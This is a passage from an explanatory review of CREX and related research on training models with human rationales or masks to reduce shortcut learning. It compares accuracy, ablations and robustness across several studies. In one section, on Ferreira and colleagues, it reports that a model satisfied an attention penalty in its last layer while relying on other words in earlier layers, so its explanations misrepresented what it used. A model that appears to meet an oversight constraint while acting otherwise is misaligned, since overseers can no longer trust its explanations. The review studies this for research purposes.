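Du and his co-authors present better accuracy on new data as an advantage of increased credibility. If so, one would expect the models whose explanations improved most to gain the most accuracy. However, the attention model's explanations improved more than the LSTM's, but its accuracy rose less on both Kaggle and Polarity. Three architectures are too few to refute the idea, especially as they differ in many other ways, but these results offer it little support.

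Other work also suggests that a model's agreement with people can change with little effect on its accuracy. As a control in their study of hospital infections, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the experts' list of important features and retrained the model. Agreement with the real list fell from 0.204 to 0.031 on their measure, but accuracy hardly changed. The probability that the model ranked a patient who became infected above one who did not went from 0.753 to 0.748. However, the test patients came from the same hospital in a later year, so patterns learned from the earlier data may still have worked.

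Bao and colleagues trained a network's attention weights to match human rationales in six tasks with beer and hotel reviews, which raised accuracy in four and lowered it in two. They did better by training a separate model to convert rationales into attention weights. They argue that rationales only mark words as relevant or irrelevant, whereas a network needs a measure of how much each word matters. Annotators also differ in what they mark. CREX is less rigid because its confident loss does not dictate how the scores inside a rationale are distributed, but the divergence measure treats an even distribution as ideal.

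### Changing the ingredients

Du and his co-authors also ran an ablation, removing parts of CREX to see what each contributes. Without any human rationales, CREX's sparsity loss penalizes every omission score, and the method still gained 1.4 and 0.7 points over ordinary training on reviews from outside the training source. Some of CREX's benefit may therefore not depend on human knowledge.

Some of the benefit must therefore come from making a network less sensitive to individual pieces of text, relevant or not. Many standard techniques have a comparable effect. Kim found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, consistently improved sentence classification performance by a relative 2% to 4%. Kim measured this on held-out data, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that gains of this size do not require human evidence.

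The content of the rationales did matter, though. Performance suffered when 10% of the annotations were wrong, which would be surprising if the penalties worked only as a general restraint. Missing annotations did much less harm. This makes sense because a missing annotation deprives the network of some guidance, while a wrong one makes the confident loss penalize real evidence and the uncertain loss reward reliance on irrelevant text. Annotators who are unsure about a review would do better to leave it unmarked than to guess.

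Networks trained with 500 rationales did about as well as those trained with all 1,500, which makes CREX cheaper to use. Bao and colleagues, citing earlier work by Zaidan and colleagues, estimate that marking rationales roughly doubles the cost of annotating a text. On that estimate, labeling 1,500 reviews and marking rationales in 500 of them would cost about as much as labeling 2,000 reviews without rationales. Marking rationales in all 1,500 would cost about as much as labeling 3,000.

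The experiments don't show whether a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on rationales or on more labeled reviews, because none of the three baselines includes additional labeled reviews. Bao and colleagues made this comparison for their own method. With 200 annotated hotel reviews, it was as accurate as a network trained without rationales on 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labeled reviews in three tasks. The rationales don't account for all of this difference, because the method had also learned from a large collection of beer reviews.

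Penalty weights above 0.25 were harmful, which helps explain why Du and his co-authors chose such small ones. In the invented beer review, a weight of 0.25 on the rationale loss would make the confident loss contribute 0.055, about half of the ordinary loss of 0.105. Ross and colleagues had recommended roughly equal contributions and warned against tuning on data that shares the training set's shortcuts. Such tuning could explain the difference. The penalties themselves may also explain it, since omission scores are an imperfect guide to what a network uses, and a strong penalty on them could suppress useful evidence.

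In the paper's timing table, training also takes about seven times as long with CREX (18.1 minutes) as without it (2.5 minutes). The main text gives the CREX time as 24 minutes and calls the method "slightly slower", which neither figure supports. An extra quarter of an hour matters little for networks of this size, but a sevenfold increase would be a serious problem for a model that already takes days to train.

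## What later experiments by Du and by others found

Du and his co-authors extended the CREX paper in *Learning credible DNNs via incorporating prior knowledge and model local explanation*, which *Knowledge and Information Systems* published online in October 2020 and in print in 2021. They report that CREX also made networks fairer and more robust to adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool a model. Less reliance on irrelevant words could explain both effects. Two of Du's other papers are more useful for judging what causes such gains, because they include ablations.

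### Masks for deepfake detectors

In September 2019, a month after the CREX paper, Du and three colleagues posted a detector for deepfakes (fake images or videos made with deep learning). Most earlier detectors scored above 90% on forgeries made by the same method as their training images, but often only about 50%, no better than guessing, on forgeries made by another method. In *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-Aware AutoEncoder*, Du, Pentyala and colleagues (2020) found that detectors often relied on parts of the image that the forger had not altered.

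Their own detector, LAE, first learns to separate real images from fake ones. It then computes a heatmap for some of the fake images, and training penalizes the difference between the heatmap and a mask that marks the forged pixels. The mask serves as a rationale. LAE computes the heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer, so it doesn't need the repeated removals that make CREX slow.

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so LAE uses them for only a few images. It finds the ten channels in that layer that best predict a forgery and selects the fake images that activate them most, which are assumed to contain the easiest shortcuts. With 800 masks, less than 3% of the training images, LAE's accuracy was 68.06% on unseen face swaps, 62.11% on unseen changes to facial attributes and 64.42% on unseen inpainting, in which software fills in part of a picture. The best earlier detectors scored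 6.52, 12.03 and 3.08 points lower.

The masks seem to have mattered a lot. Without the mask penalty, the network scored 50.54% on unseen face swaps, 17.5 points lower than with it. The extra training stage alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because accuracy was only 53.05% when the authors kept that stage but cut the penalty's weight to a tenth. LAE's selection of images also helped, giving accuracy 11.67 points higher on average than a random selection of the same size. However, the authors did not try masks of the wrong region, so they can't rule out that some of the gain came from strongly constraining the heatmaps, whatever region the masks marked.

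Their comparison of penalty weights also supports the warning by Ross and colleagues about tuning. The setting that scored highest on familiar forgeries, at 96.90%, scored only 50.61% on unseen ones. A developer who could test only on familiar forgeries would have had no reason to choose the setting that reached 68.06% on unseen ones.

### Finding shortcuts without rationales

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), Du, Manjunatha and colleagues tried an approach that needs no human evidence. They worked mainly with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, which researchers then train on a particular task. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People who write contradictions for such datasets often use words like "not" and "never", which a model can learn as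 shortcuts.

The method, LTGR, uses explanations to find the training examples in which this happens. An example's shortcut score $b$, between 0 and 1, depends on two things. One is whether either of the two words that contributed most to the prediction is among the 5% most strongly associated with a label. The other is how closely the explanation after the first pass through the data matches the final one, since models tend to learn shortcuts early. A second copy of the model then learns partly from softened versions of the first copy's probabilities $p_j$:

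$$s_j=\frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}$$

If the first copy gives the three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, a shortcut score of 0.5 softens them to about 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. A score of 1 makes all three equal. The second copy is therefore trained to be less confident when a shortcut is present. LTGR is not a form of explanation regularization, because it never penalizes the explanations.

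LTGR raised BERT's accuracy from 52.17% to 58.03% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, with no loss on the original task. But accuracy still reached 55.28% when the shortcut scores were randomly reassigned among the training examples, so about half of the gain did not depend on finding the shortcuts. On another set, made of pairs that a model gets wrong if it reads only one of the two sentences, LTGR raised accuracy from 75.38% to 77.12%, while random scores lowered it to 73.66%.

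Du has continued to work on ways to use explanations, for example as a co-author of *Usable XAI* (2024), which deals with large language models. He also kept studying how to explain finished models, and in 2021 he and several colleagues published a mathematical framework that covers many existing explanation methods.

### Fourteen tasks and four language models

Several independent groups have tested the general idea of training on marked evidence, but they used other models and methods, so their results bear only indirectly on CREX.

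Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, described earlier results as "heterogeneous" and ran a broad comparison. They trained four pretrained language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 tasks, including judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing arguments, with three runs for each combination. An extra loss pushed the attention weights in each model's last layer toward the rationale.

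Average performance rose in 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT and for GPT-Neo, in 7 for Pythia and in 8 for ModernBERT. That is 27 of 56 combinations, about as many as chance would produce if the rationales made no difference. But judging by the variation between runs, five of BERT's six gains were consistent, compared with three of seven for Pythia, two of eight for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. Kamp and colleagues caution that three runs are very few for such estimates.

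These results count against CREX less than they seem to, because in 13 of the 14 tasks the test texts came from the same source as the training texts, so any shortcuts the models had learned still worked. CREX made little difference to accuracy under those conditions either. In the remaining task, the models had to recognize arguments about topics absent from the training data. BERT's F1 score, which reflects both missed arguments and false alarms, rose by 14% on these new topics but by only 1% on familiar ones. The other three models did not benefit on the new topics.

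### Whether models use the marked words

Kamp and colleagues cite *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) as an example of a disappointing result on new data. Average scores on new data actually rose slightly in that study. The problem was that the models did not seem to rely more on the rationales.

Ferreira and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on short film-review excerpts and tested it on full film reviews and on reviews from Yelp and Amazon, with 15 runs per method. They applied the penalty to the last layer's attention weights in some runs and to attention combined across all layers in others. They then examined the models with explanation methods they had not used in training, such as DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

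They also trained some models under a stricter rule that kept the explanation penalty close to its minimum. The table shows how well each explanation ranked marked words above unmarked ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column gives the models' average F1 score across four outside datasets.

| Training | Agreement, by the explanation used in training | Agreement, by DecompX | Average score on outside data |
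|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer attention, usual penalty | 78.6 (was 35.6) | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| All-layer attention, usual penalty | 28.7 (was 27.9) | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Last-layer attention, strict rule | 87.6 (was 35.6) | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| All-layer attention, strict rule | 89.1 (was 27.9) | 81.3 | 88.1 |

With the usual penalty on last-layer attention, the explanation matched the rationales much better, but explanations from DecompX showed almost no change. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in the last layer while using other words in earlier layers. The usual penalty on all-layer attention hardly changed any explanation, yet the score on outside data rose almost as much as with the last-layer penalty. Only the strict rule on attention or gradients across the whole network clearly increased how much models relied on the marked words,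 and those models did worse on outside data.

These rationales came from an automatic rule applied to people's ratings of phrases, not from people marking the evidence for each label, so they may have left out words that the model needed.

A CREX network couldn't satisfy its penalty in quite the same way, because omission scores depend on the network's final output rather than a single layer. It could still rely on two sentences that carry the same signal without the omission scores showing it, and the credibility measure in *Learning Credible Deep Neural Networks with Rationale Regularization* would not detect this. Checking the trained networks with a second explanation method would be an easy way to find out whether this happens.

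The study by Ferreira and colleagues also casts some doubt on the size of CREX's gains. On full film reviews, the ordinary model's score had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. If the CREX networks varied as much, the difference between two averages of three runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points by chance, and even the convolutional network's gain of 4.1 points would not be convincing. The two studies used very different networks, so this is only a warning, but it is a good reason to repeat the CREX experiments with more runs.

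Pretraining may explain why the later gains are smaller. Ferreira and colleagues' ordinary pretrained model scored 91.2 on IMDb film reviews, although it had trained only on short excerpts. The ordinary networks in the CREX paper trained on full reviews and used pretrained word vectors, but not a pretrained language model. They reached only about 74% accuracy on IMDb reviews. The measures and training sets differ, but a pretrained model leaves less for rationales to improve.

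### Strong shifts and random evidence

Marked evidence should help most when a shortcut that worked in training fails badly in the test. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, created this situation with chest X-rays from two imaging centers. In the training data, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from one center, while in the test data 90% came from the other. An ordinary network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 70% of the time, compared with 93% when the disease had no connection with the center.

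The researchers used masks to discourage the network from using the edges of the images, where the two centers' X-rays differed. One penalty on gradients outside the mask raised the figure from 70% to 74%. Ross and colleagues' penalty lowered it to 57%, although it had worked against planted shortcuts. Scrambling the pixels outside the mask during training raised it the most, to 77%, but the results varied widely between runs. When disease and center were unrelated, the masks barely helped, and some methods made the results worse.

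In a second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The ordinary network did far worse than chance, at 20%. The best method raised this to 68% by making the network represent each image similarly whether or not everything outside the expert's mask was scrambled. Yet the network's heatmaps overlapped less with the experts' masks than before. Viviano and colleagues found that accuracy and agreement between heatmaps and masks rose together on artificial images with a planted shortcut, but not on real X-rays. This may be because a mask can't remove a shortcut inside the marked region. The researchers also tuned their methods on data in which the shortcut was reversed, an advantage that developers rarely have.

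Even a large gain under a strong shift in the data may be unrelated to the human evidence. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often ignore the picture and guess the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers tested them on data whose common answers differed from those in training, and compared two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to use the image regions people consider relevant.

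| Regions that training favored | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

Accuracy rose by eight or nine points whether the regions were right, wrong or random. Shrestha and colleagues got a similar result, 48.9%, with a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers toward zero on 1% of the training examples. They argue that all these methods helped by weakening the model's bias toward the common answers. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%, and it did worse than ordinary training on a dataset whose common answers were the same in training and testing.

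The human evidence may have mattered so little because the models' shortcut was to guess from the questions, while HINT and SCR acted on the pictures. CREX acts on the text that may contain the shortcut, which could be why wrong annotations did so much harm there. The content of the masks probably mattered for LAE too, but there is no direct evidence because LAE was not tested with wrong masks.

### Which rationales help

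Some rationales are also much more useful than others. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) gave a trained BERT model only the rationale instead of the full text. Accuracy on a reading comprehension dataset rose from 68% to 74%, so cutting the text down to the rationale usually removed more distraction than information. But the model still got 26% of the examples wrong from the rationale alone, and it answered about a quarter of these correctly from the full text.

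The rationales lost their advantage over the full text once about 40% of their words were missing, while adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much milder effect. Kamp and colleagues found something similar in a hate speech dataset with several annotators per text. Models mostly did better with rationales that included every word any annotator had marked than with those limited to the words all of them had marked.

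Du and his co-authors found the reverse with CREX, which tolerated missing annotations but not wrong ones. The difference may be due to the experiments' designs. Carton and colleagues' model received only the rationale, so any word missing from it was lost. A CREX network receives the whole text and can still use an unmarked word, although it is penalized for doing so.

Carton and colleagues then changed how models learn from rationales, for example by penalizing omissions more than additions and by ignoring rationales that misled the model. Accuracy rose 3% over the baselines on the reading comprehension dataset but only 0.4% on another. It is still hard to know in advance which rationales will be worth using. Kamp and colleagues expected training to help most when the rationale alone was enough for a confident prediction, but their results did not support this.

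### Explanations written in words

Researchers who work with larger language models often put explanations in the prompt instead of changing the model as CREX does. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies, by Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024), in which models such as Mistral-7B improved when their prompts included explanations produced by post-hoc methods.

Another approach is to train a model to write its own explanation. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B, both small by 2026 standards, to produce a label and a plain-language explanation. They tested the models on 19 outside datasets covering inference between sentences, fact-checking and detecting false statements in summaries. Training on a small number of examples worked about as well as training on the full dataset, and the source of the examples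 mattered more than how the researchers selected them.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with more accurate labels tended to write better explanations. This doesn't show that learning to explain made the labels more accurate, since a more capable model may be better at both labeling and explaining. Training on written explanations also constrains a model's use of evidence less directly than CREX does, because the model could cite the right evidence in its explanation and still base its label on a shortcut.
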